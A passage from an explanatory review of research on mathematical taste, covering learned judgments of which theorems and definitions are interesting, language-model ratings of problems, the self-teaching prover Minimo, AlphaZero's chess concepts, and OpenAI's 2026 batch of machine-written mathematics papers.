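These shares are somewhat high because each evaluator's choices helped set the shared weights. Gangloff also ran a harder test, learning weights from one record and applying them to another, for every combination. The same formula then gives shares ranging from 73%, for weights learned from named results and applied to main results, to 95%. The three groups agree on a good deal, but a program that had seen only one record would miss part of what the other groups value.

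The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. They also favour statements that differ from earlier ones in the library. The groups differ mainly in emphasis. For instance, curators care most about height, while the people who write the files put more weight on novelty and hardly any on statement length.

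Gangloff did not find that different subfields weight the features differently, although Gowers's account of two mathematical cultures suggests they should. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted choices in that subfield slightly worse than weights fitted to all of Mathlib, with AUROCs 0.010 to 0.026 lower. Across about 30 categories of papers on the preprint site arXiv, the difference was practically zero.

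This result shows that a program gains nothing by fitting these particular features to each subfield separately, but it does not establish that subfields have the same taste. Weights fitted to one subfield are noisier because they rest on fewer examples. The features are also too crude to express some likely disagreements. For example, an algebraist may prize a classification while a probabilist prizes a sharp estimate, but the features record only that both theorems have long proofs.

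Individual authors have stable but weak preferences about which results to put in the introduction. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each one's papers into two halves, and estimated from each half how the author's choices departed from the norm. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's field. Taking these preferences into account raised the AUROC on an author's remaining papers by only 0.008.

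### Other libraries, ordinary papers and later choices

The evaluators in Mathlib all belong to one community and might agree only because they learned to value the same things. Gangloff therefore applied Mathlib's shared weights to two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, which have their own logics, libraries and contributors. This test used five structural features that can be computed without a language model.

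| Library and record | Mathlib's weights | Weights fitted to that library |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, 100 famous theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 famous theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Mathlib's weights transfer well to theorems named after people, such as Sylow's theorems in algebra. They fail on other named results, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, and rank these below unnamed results more often than not. People evidently name theorems for more than one reason, and a score that favours deep proofs captures only some of those reasons. Such a score would presumably put most of the textbook laws in Wolfram's test near the bottom.

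The successes are also less independent than they look. All three libraries use the same list of 100 famous theorems, which is one of the four lists behind Mathlib's own record, and Sylow's theorems have the same name everywhere, so Metamath's contributors did not choose these theorems afresh. They chose more independently which theorems to annotate with a textbook reference, and Mathlib's weights reach only 0.547 on those annotations. The test is better evidence that famous theorems have long, deep proofs in any logic than that separate communities arrive at the same taste.

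The features are much weaker on ordinary papers. For 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018, Gangloff tried to predict which results appeared in the introduction. Features of the statement gave an AUROC of 0.529, barely above chance. Features of the proof reached 0.626 and the judge 0.669. The task is harder than in Mathlib because it involves telling a paper's main theorem from its other theorems rather than from a library full of small lemmas. Informal proofs also leave out most of the steps and references that Lean requires, so the program cannot measure height properly.

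A learned taste would be more useful to a research program if it could predict opinions that nobody has formed yet. Gangloff trained the model on the January 2024 versions of Mathlib's curated lists and used it to rank the theorems that were not yet on them. Its AUROC for identifying the 90 theorems that curators later added was 0.831, compared with 0.889 for the judge. But many of these theorems, such as Roth's, were already classics, and it is easier to predict that a curator will eventually add a classic than to predict how a new result will be received.

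Later papers sometimes cite a specific theorem by number, and predicting which results they cite is a harder test. Within a paper, the features and judge together predicted this with an AUROC of 0.601. The authors' own signals, which are whether they stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, did better at 0.625. Adding the features and judge to those signals raised the AUROC by 0.025. The predictions do not seem to depend on the language models' memory of the papers, since both methods were better at picking out the main results of papers posted after the models were released.

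### Choosing between versions of a theorem

A program that generates theorems will often produce many versions of the same one. For example, the theorem that every whole number is a sum of at most four squares implies that every multiple of six is a sum of at most four squares, and that every whole number is a sum of at most five. A mathematician would discard both variants immediately.

To see whether the features could do the same, Gangloff had a language model write variants of about 1,500 singled-out theorems. Some variants were special cases, some were weaker or more general, and some were trivial. After Lean had accepted the statements and an automated prover had proved them, the groups had a median of six candidates each, including the real theorem.

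With the trivial variants removed, feature weights trained for this task put the real theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice. This result came almost entirely from features that measure how surprising a statement is after the text that precedes it in its file. People wrote that text to lead up to the real theorem, so it reveals which statement that is.

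Without those features, the program picked the real theorem in 33% of the full groups, where chance is 21%. Even this modest gain was misleading, because the weights had picked up patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. When Gangloff trained the weights on every type of variant except one and tested them on the type left out, the program was close to chance against weaker and more general versions, and it picked the real theorem over special cases only 16% of the time.

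This failure matters more than the small AUROCs on ordinary papers, because choosing between versions of a theorem is the kind of choice that requires taste. Their proofs have nearly the same height, length and ingredients, but one version is the right statement because of how much it establishes and what else it can help prove. Gangloff suggests comparing versions by what each lets a program prove. That comparison would need no further information about people, provided the program already had some other theorems worth proving.

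### Asking people directly

Records of choices do not include the reasons for them. In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti listed eight filters that programs use to find interesting theorems, such as the number of symbols in a formula or the number of steps in its derivation. They called the filters speculative because nobody had checked them against experts' opinions.

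They also offered a proof that surveys are unavoidable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every theorem-producing program whether it will ever produce an interesting theorem. This is correct, but the same argument applies to theorems about triangles, which are easy to recognise, so it doesn't show that recognising interest requires a survey. The reason to ask experts is that nobody has a definition of interest they would all accept.

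The survey followed two years later. Gangloff reports that Quaresma and Graziani's *Towards a structural analysis of interesting geometric theorems* (2026) found six dimensions in the experts' answers: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A program could estimate depth from a proof, but historical relevance depends on who asked the question, when, and how many people failed to answer it.

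In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments of problems, instead of theorems, with those of language models. They recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person thought about each of ten school-competition problems, or altered versions of them, for at least a minute before rating it for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The researchers also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting.

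The contestants most often found a problem interesting because its statement was simple and elegant, its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, or its solution was elegant. This is almost the opposite of the preference in Mathlib for theorems that build on many layers of earlier results. The two groups were answering different questions, since a good problem to solve in an afternoon should need little background, while a result worth keeping in a library often takes a lot of background to reach.

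### How well language models match people's ratings

Mishra and colleagues tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4, and several versions of Qwen and Mistral. They measured agreement by R², the proportion of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² between the models' average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human raters. A score above 0.72 doesn't show that a model judges more like a human than people do, because the average of all the raters is steadier than the average of half of them. The study used only 18 problems, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?", so a few extreme cases could have changed the figures considerably.

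The models' ratings of interest followed their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The R² between the two was 0.47 for a typical person, above 0.8 for most of the models, and 0.96 for o3. Some of this gap may be noise, since each person rated a problem once while the researchers sampled most models 20 times. But a model that rates problems as interesting because they are hard would be bad at choosing problems for a program that can generate endless hard, pointless ones.

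The models' ratings also failed to reproduce how much people disagree. When Mishra and colleagues compared the full spread of ratings for each problem, two halves of the human group differed by an average of 9.5 points on the 100-point scale. Only Mistral 7B, a small and old model, came close, differing from people by 12.4 points. The other models differed from people by 15.6 to 21.9 points. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the difference to 9.1 points, about the same as between the two halves of the human group.

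Models agreed with people even less on problems that language models had written. The best model's ratings of these problems had a correlation of 0.336 with people's (R² = 0.11), and models that matched people on human-written problems did no better than the rest. Together with the failure on variants of theorems, this suggests that learned judgments of interest work best on material that people produced, whereas a discovery program needs them for material that it produced itself.

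Developers already rely on such judgments. The project behind *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, began with 2,649 open conjectures and prompted Google's Gemini to select 500 that were, among other things, "mathematically interesting". For 47% of the benchmark's conjectures, the sequence's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists no links or references, so a judge has had little human opinion about conjectures of this kind to learn from.

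Outside mathematics, training a model on experts' ratings does not clearly predict their interest better than asking a language model. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), which Gangloff cites, used evaluations by 100 research group leaders. GPT-4o predicted which ideas these experts would find interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67. A model trained on their ratings reached 0.64, though it was more precise among its top-ranked ideas.

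The models in both studies are now old. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones on research ideas from many fields. Two PhD researchers, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated 2,000 ideas. The team then trained a separate model on each rater's scores and tested how often it correctly predicted which of two ideas a given rater preferred.

| Ratings used for training | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
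|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's well, but the AI ratings predicted both researchers' poorly, in one case worse than guessing. The AI raters agreed with one another far more than with the researchers, and a model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's preferences 91% of the time. Two people are too few to represent researchers in general, and the rating methods differed somewhat, because the AI raters added up seven scores while the people gave one overall rating. Still, newer models have evidently not converged on human taste just by becoming more capable.

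### Citations as a reward

Expert ratings are expensive, but citation counts already exist for millions of papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one had many more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from only the titles, abstracts and dates. The best model picked correctly in 89.7% of mathematics pairs, up from 79.9% before training and ahead of GPT-5.4 at 84.8%. It scored 86.5% on mathematics papers from 2025, after the training period. A version trained only on computer science papers reached 83.3% on mathematics, so part of what it learned was not specific to computer science.

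Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of the same kind to train another model, which read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the fraction of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three other language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Neither human experts nor experiments tested the ideas, so the result shows that the model learned to produce ideas that language models prefer, but not whether those ideas were better.

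It is also unclear what the citation judge learned. Without further training, it predicted which of two machine-learning papers had received higher scores from peer reviewers 88.5% of the time, and which of two papers had attracted more attention online 86.3% of the time. The judge may have learned to recognise quality, if good papers win citations, praise and attention, but it may equally have learned which topics and abstracts draw notice. Its advantage over untrained models persisted when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author, institution and topic, which makes explanations based only on those factors less likely.

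Either way, the judge is a model of people, because it forecasts what researchers will do. In one example, its reasoning takes into account a paper's citation momentum and how quickly researchers in the area move on, and it predicts more citations for the paper on the more enduring topic. The 15 features of a theorem contain much less information about how researchers behave.

### Whether being singled out is the same as being interesting

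Gangloff acknowledges several ways in which the results mathematicians single out can differ from the interesting ones. Mathematicians cite and name the work of famous colleagues more often than equally good work by others. The first version of a theorem usually gets the name, even if a later one is better. A curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and dozens of papers may cite a dull lemma because they need it. Interesting results can also go unnoticed in papers that few people read.

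The defence is that these distortions affect different records. Fame influences names and citations, but does not determine what a Mathlib contributor lists as a file's main result. The features also do not include who proved a theorem, so favouritism should mostly add noise. This is a reasonable reply to distortions confined to one record, but not to those shared by all of them. For example, the profession gives credit for difficult proofs. If mathematicians single out hard theorems partly for that reason, the weight on long, deep proofs measures credit as well as interest, and comparing the records would not reveal this.

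Even a file on a dull topic has main results, so that label shows which theorems matter most to a file, whether or not the file matters. Someone also thought every theorem in Mathlib worth formalising, including the ones that no evaluator singled out. The weights therefore distinguish the prominent parts of human mathematics from its supporting parts, but they were learned without examples of the endless conjunctions and patternless formulas outside it. A program searching for high scores could raise a theorem's height by deriving it through a long chain of pointless lemmas, since height counts the links regardless of their content.

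Gangloff counts intellectual trends as part of interest, not as a distortion of it, because an evaluator's interest includes the interests of its time. On this definition, being singled out is close to being interesting, and learning what is interesting means learning about a community. The definition also implies that foliations became less interesting when Thurston's colleagues left the field, even though it still had open questions. Someone who thinks the colleagues were mistaken must treat their choices as evidence about the mathematics, and sometimes as bad evidence. On that view, a judge trained on citations from those years would presumably have repeated the mistake.

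## Natural definitions, and whether a system without human data would find the same ones

Mathematicians often treat finding the right definition as an achievement in itself, and they call the successful ones natural. If naturalness comes from the mathematics, a system without human data should arrive at many of the same definitions, but if it comes from mathematicians, a system would have to learn it from them.

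### Two definitions of a prime

School textbooks define a prime as a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Under another definition, a number above 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Six fails this test because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 but neither 4 nor 9. Among the ordinary whole numbers, both definitions give 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, so the choice between them seems not to matter.

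It matters in a larger number system. Take all numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers (positive, negative or zero) and √−5 is a number whose square is −5. In this system 6 has two factorisations:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

We can show that 2 has no further factors by defining the size of a + b√−5 as a² + 5b². The size of a product is the product of the sizes, and 2 has size 4, so any factorisation of 2 that doesn't use 1 or −1 would need two numbers of size 2. No number has this size, because a² + 5b² is at least 5 unless b is 0, and no whole number has the square 2. So 2 still meets the school definition. But it divides the product of 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 without dividing either of them, since half of either number is not in the system. By the definition about products, 2 is not prime here.

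Mathematicians now call such a number irreducible and reserve the word "prime" for the property about products, in large part because of Richard Dedekind's work in the nineteenth century. He restored unique factorisation by factoring ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of numbers that is closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system, such as the set of all multiples of 6. The ideal of multiples of 6 is a product of four prime ideals, P × P × Q × R. Here "prime" means the property about products, carried over to ideals. Grouping the four as (P × P) × (Q × R) gives 2 × 3, and (P × Q) × (P × R) gives the other factorisation.

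Nobody could have learned this by comparing the two definitions on ordinary whole numbers. Tsoukalas and colleagues use the school definition to illustrate how their program FERMAT represents primes, but the other definition would have selected the same numbers in FERMAT's number theory.

### Fruitfulness

Tappenden argues in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that a definition's value lies in what it makes possible. He quotes a textbook remark that Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus, is trivial once its terms are properly defined, yet has significant consequences. The consequences must be significant because every theorem also has endless trivial ones. Tappenden's main test of significance is whether a consequence helps explain why something is true. He adds that definitions that are equivalent in one setting can stop being equivalent in a larger one, as the definitions of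 a prime do, and that the larger setting can show which of them explained the original facts.

His chief example is the Legendre symbol, which mathematicians introduced to state a law about remainders. Take two different odd primes, p and q. One can ask whether any square leaves the same remainder as p on division by q, and then ask the same question with p and q exchanged. The law of quadratic reciprocity is that the two answers agree, unless p and q both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they differ. The Legendre symbol (n/p), where the line does not mean division, is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n on division by p, −1 if none does, and 0 if p divides n. It reduces the law to one line:

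(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4)

For 3 and 7, the exponent is 2 × 6 ÷ 4 = 3, so the right side is −1. Squares divided by 7 leave only the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4. Since 3 is not among them, (3/7) is −1. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves remainder 1, which is a square, so (7/3) is 1 and the product is also −1.

The Legendre symbol moves the separate cases out of the theorem and into the definition. Anyone can unify things that way, and Tappenden's example is a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, based on the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn". He argues that the Legendre symbol is different because mathematicians study it in its own right and have found that it has a rich structure. For example, (ab/p) always equals (a/p) × (b/p). No square leaves remainder 3 or 5 on division by 7, so (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1. Their product is 1, which matches (15/7), because 15 leaves remainder 1,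 as the square 1 does. An arbitrary list of cases would be unlikely to follow such a rule. The symbol also shortens proofs. Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, and Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to reduce them to two.

A machine could discover the multiplication rule and count the cases saved without any information about mathematicians. Deciding what needs explaining without reference to people is harder. Mathematicians have produced more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, partly because the law astonishes them and the early proofs did not explain why it holds. A machine that already had one proof might have no reason to look for another. Yet the search for new proofs led mathematicians to larger number systems, including those in which the definitions of a prime are no longer equivalent.

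The choice of number system also affects which definition looks better. In the system of even numbers alone, 60 = 2 × 30 = 6 × 10, and none of these four factors is a product of two even numbers, so unique factorisation fails again. But no even number has the property about products within this system, so that definition would select nothing. The even numbers are a classroom example, whereas numbers of the form a + b√−5 come up as soon as someone asks which whole numbers equal x² + 5y². That question is short enough for a machine to reach without help. The machine would probably favour the same definition as mathematicians if it pursued such questions, but it might not if it pursued others.

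### Definitions shaped by argument and by the body

The philosopher Imre Lakatos put more weight on how definitions change. Tanswell (2018) explains in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts* that Lakatos saw mathematical concepts as dynamic and open to improvement. His best-known example, in *Proofs and Refutations*, is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with bevelled faces gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

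Lakatos imagines a class arguing about such examples. The pupils can declare that a picture frame isn't a proper polyhedron, or they can look for the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible with a picture frame. A pupil who restricts the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way has used the failed proof to define a new concept. Topologists later studied V − E + F in its own right, because they can use it to work out how many holes a surface has.

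A machine could do all this with a prover, a search for counterexamples and some reason to repair a failed theorem instead of dropping it. But its definitions might depend on which counterexample it found first and which theorem it judged worth repairing. Two machines could therefore start from the same axioms and reach different definitions without either making a mistake.

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical concepts from bodily experience through metaphor. In their account, arithmetic, for example, draws on collecting objects and moving along a path. If they are right, a system without a body would lack the source of our concepts and might form different ones.

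The school definition of a prime suits their account well. Twelve pebbles can be arranged in three rows of four, but seven can only form a single row. In number theory, however, the property about products replaced this definition because it worked for ideals, not because it resembled anything people do with pebbles. Bodily experience may therefore explain how people first reached a concept better than it explains which version they kept.

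### What predicts the main definitions in Mathlib

If mathematicians value definitions for their fruitfulness, later use should predict which ones they single out. Gangloff tested this on the 43,306 definitions that people wrote for Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors had listed 2,735 of these as main definitions. The table compares the AUROCs for main definitions with those for main theorems.

| What ranks the items | Main theorems | Main definitions |
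|---|---|---|
| Features available from the start | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

Later use is the best predictor for definitions, although it is the weakest for theorems, and the judge is barely better than chance on definitions. A taste learned from theorems also does not transfer to definitions. When Gangloff ranked definitions using weights fitted to theorems, including weights for later use, the AUROC was only 0.522, compared with 0.682 for weights fitted to definitions.

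These results fit Tappenden's view, but an AUROC of 0.677 leaves much unexplained. It is also unclear whether Mathlib's contributors use a definition often because it is fruitful or because their community had already decided that its subject was important.

As Collas pointed out, later use is also unknown when someone has to judge a new notion. Gangloff therefore took 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used tenth in a later version. Adding a definition's form to a program that already took its current use into account changed the AUROC by −0.002. When the target was the tenth whose use grew most, the gain was 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Gangloff concludes that a definition's form does not predict its later use. The test is less conclusive for new definitions, because form might still help when there is no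 record of use.

Gangloff advises keeping a new definition provisionally, stating and proving results with it, and judging it by how much it helps. A machine could do this without information about people, but the outcome would depend on which results it tried to prove, as with compression scores.

### What Minimo finds from axioms alone

The strongest mathematical AI systems learned from human writing, so their work cannot show whether human definitions are inevitable. Gangloff observes that even in their striking results of 2026, such as an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the systems used only existing concepts and worked toward goals stated in those concepts.

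Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a fair test. It starts with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and a randomly initialized language model trained on no text. Such a model would normally produce gibberish, so when it writes a conjecture, Minimo restricts it at each step to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Minimo then searches for a proof of each conjecture, using the same model to choose which steps to try.

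After each round, Minimo trains the model on the proofs it found. It rates a statement's difficulty by the probability the model gave to the steps of its proof. Statements with the least probable tenth of proofs count as hard, and those with the most probable half count as trivial. The model learns to produce conjectures of a requested difficulty, and the goal is to get hard ones that it can still prove. Which statements count as hard changes as the prover improves.

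At first Minimo proves about 10% to 20% of its conjectures, but it also learns from failed proof searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains as if that had been the goal. When Poesia and colleagues switched this feature off, the conjectures that Minimo could prove became easy and remained so.

With the feature on, Minimo made clear progress in five rounds of 200 conjectures. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Poesia and colleagues also tested Minimo on theorems that people had chosen: 35 laws of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Its success rate rose on both sets. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m.

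So practicing on problems it posed itself improved Minimo's instrumental taste, and the improvement carried over to theorems that matter to people. The test does not show that Minimo would have chosen those theorems itself, because people selected them from those that a prover could reach directly from the axioms.

Minimo's own choices were much less like a mathematician's. By the last round, its group-theory conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every element g,

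if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

The element e is the identity, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Removing the superfluous e's turns the conclusion into e = (g⁻¹)², which is the hypothesis. Minimo was designed to produce difficult statements, and padding a trivial statement with e's makes it difficult for a prover that starts every proof from the axioms.

Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo never adds a definition or a lemma, so it mostly finds harder conjectures by making statements longer. It therefore cannot show whether a system without human data would find human definitions. It also started with some human definitions, such as the group axioms, which mathematicians reached in the nineteenth century after long experience with particular examples.

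### Human concepts in a chess program

Chess is a better-studied case of a machine forming concepts without human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from the rules and random settings, learned by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. It always had a goal against which to test its concepts, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Poesia and colleagues point out that mathematics has no comparable rule to determine which statement to work on.

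To test whether those concepts resembled ours, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used positions from human games. For each position, they computed the value of a human concept, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They then fitted a simple formula to predict this value from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, and tested it on new positions.

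Many concepts were easy to predict. The formulas accounted for over 75% of the variation in the overall score from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote human chess knowledge into it. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's own evaluations. As training went on, the estimates approached the values that beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

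This is good evidence that people's chess concepts are not just human habits, but the method could detect only concepts that people already had. A successful formula shows that the network contains the information, or something closely correlated with it, but doesn't show that the network uses it. The formulas also failed for some human concepts, many of them about pawns, although the method may have been poorly suited to these.

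McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero more than once from different random settings. Human concepts emerged in much the same way in the two runs they compared, but the runs did not all settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black's third move can be a6, a pawn move, or Nf6, a knight move known as the Berlin defence. The table gives the probability each trained network assigned to these moves.

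| Training run | Pawn to a6 | Knight to f6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

Neither move is much better in theory, so a run that happened to favour one would have gained little by switching. Systems that do mathematics might similarly agree on a definition when it is clearly more useful than the alternatives, and differ by chance when several work equally well.

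AlphaZero's choice of first moves also developed differently from that of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. A machine could likewise reach familiar mathematics in a different order than people did.

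### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed, so that the concepts were likely to be advanced.

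They then applied two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

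The smallest improvement was a single puzzle, and the study had no control group, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain. The filters also limited the grandmasters to concepts that another network could learn. The study is evidence that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts, but we cannot infer from it what share they can learn.

Many of the ideas combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to an obvious square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then planned to bring it back. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Another AlphaZero plan exposed its own king to gain space, and the same grandmaster called the key pawn advance "not natural".

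Schut and colleagues suggest that some of the differences come from circumstances. Human players tire, run short of time and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often prefer a quick or safe win. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and gains nothing by winning sooner. Venkatesh similarly suggested that arithmetic modulo a prime may stand out to mathematicians because of human limits. If chess is a guide, mathematicians could learn to use some of the concepts that a machine without those limits prefers.

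The analogy with AlphaZero is weakest for evaluative taste. AlphaZero and human players had the same goal, winning, so their agreement shows which concepts help to win, not which goals a machine would choose. The rules of the game also stayed fixed, whereas a new definition in mathematics changes which questions people ask next, so a small early difference between two systems could grow.

### Constraint and accident

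Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics with evolution. Physical law and natural selection strongly constrain living things, but many features of life depended on chance events. The researchers think it would be too bold to assume that people had to discover the mathematics they did, in the order they did. They propose modelling this history as a series of networks, each containing the statements and concepts under discussion at one time. The network can grow only at a limited rate and by steps that are feasible to compute, so what people study next depends partly on what they are studying now.

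Vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, which suggests that this design is a good solution to a common problem. But the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and behind them in octopuses. Similarly, a system without human data may arrive at prime numbers as we did, but choose differently between equally good definitions.

Biologists can tell the two apart because evolution has produced eyes many times. Human mathematics offers fewer independent attempts. In the late seventeenth century, Seki Takakazu in Japan and Gottfried Leibniz in Germany both arrived at determinants, numbers that help solve systems of linear equations. This is evidence of convergence, but both were humans working on the same kind of problem.

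Researchers could extend a program like Minimo so that it makes its own definitions, run it many times from different random settings, and record which definitions recur. Those that appeared in nearly every run would probably depend little on chance. They might still depend on the programmers' choice of axioms, operations and reward, so the researchers would need to vary these as well. A definition that kept recurring would be a good candidate for one that a mathematics-only system could find without a model of mathematicians. If the system needed people's more accidental choices, it would still have to learn them from people.

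## Who chooses the problems and results in machine mathematics today

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but people had posed nearly all of them. A formula can also determine what a program explores, or a language model can propose its own conjectures. Because machines now write hundreds of papers, AI systems have also begun to help select which results people should read. These arrangements differ greatly in how much a system needs to know about people.

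### Which steps call for taste

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics on its own. The table shortens them and adds the kind of taste each seems to require.

| The program must | Taste required |
|---|---|
| 1. Use a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts | None |
| 2. Produce proofs that someone can check | Instrumental |
| 3. Recognise whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows | Instrumental at most |
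| 4. Propose new theorems and prove them | Instrumental for the proofs, evaluative to avoid pointless proposals |
| 5. Propose new definitions | Evaluative, to avoid pointless ones |
| 6. Select a few proposals as its discoveries | Evaluative |
| 7. Give reasons for the selection | Evaluative |
| 8. Produce a research programme, not just a proof | Both |
| 9. Have independent evidence that the selection was good | Someone else's evaluative taste, or an objective test |
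| 10. Keep making discoveries when it runs in a loop on its own results | Both |

A program that only answers people's questions can skip most of the steps that need evaluative taste. One that chooses what to prove does not necessarily need a model of mathematicians either, since it could select theorems by how much they shorten other proofs. But poor taste does more harm when a program runs in a loop, because each round builds on what the program kept from the round before.

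Barkeshli and colleagues also had several leading language models rate existing discovery programs against the ten criteria, so their assessment of machine discovery relied partly on systems trained on human writing.

### Problems that people supply

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the papers into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

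Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analyzed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They found that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of the original 4,000) and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors less than a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

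Almost every result came from one agent and one prompt. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even at $1,000 an attempt, trying all 4,000 problems would cost $4 million. A company that can afford this doesn't need to guess which problems on its list are within reach, so cheap proofs make that kind of taste less important. The company still needs a list, because formal mathematics contains far too many statements to try them all.

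The origin of OpenAI's list is only partly clear. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, but the papers' titles show where many of the problems came from. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the 372 groups, covers conjectures named after Hadwiger, Mahler, Kaplansky and Crouzeix, among others. Mathematicians had posed these questions and passed them on to one another.

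The October release also includes a proposed solution to at least one problem from a benchmark that specialists wrote. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes this benchmark as a set of open problems that its creators expected publicly available models to fail. GPT-6 Astra failed when given two hours of computing per problem. But the researchers had begun working with OpenAI in July, and its internal models returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, ten of which the researchers judged genuine.

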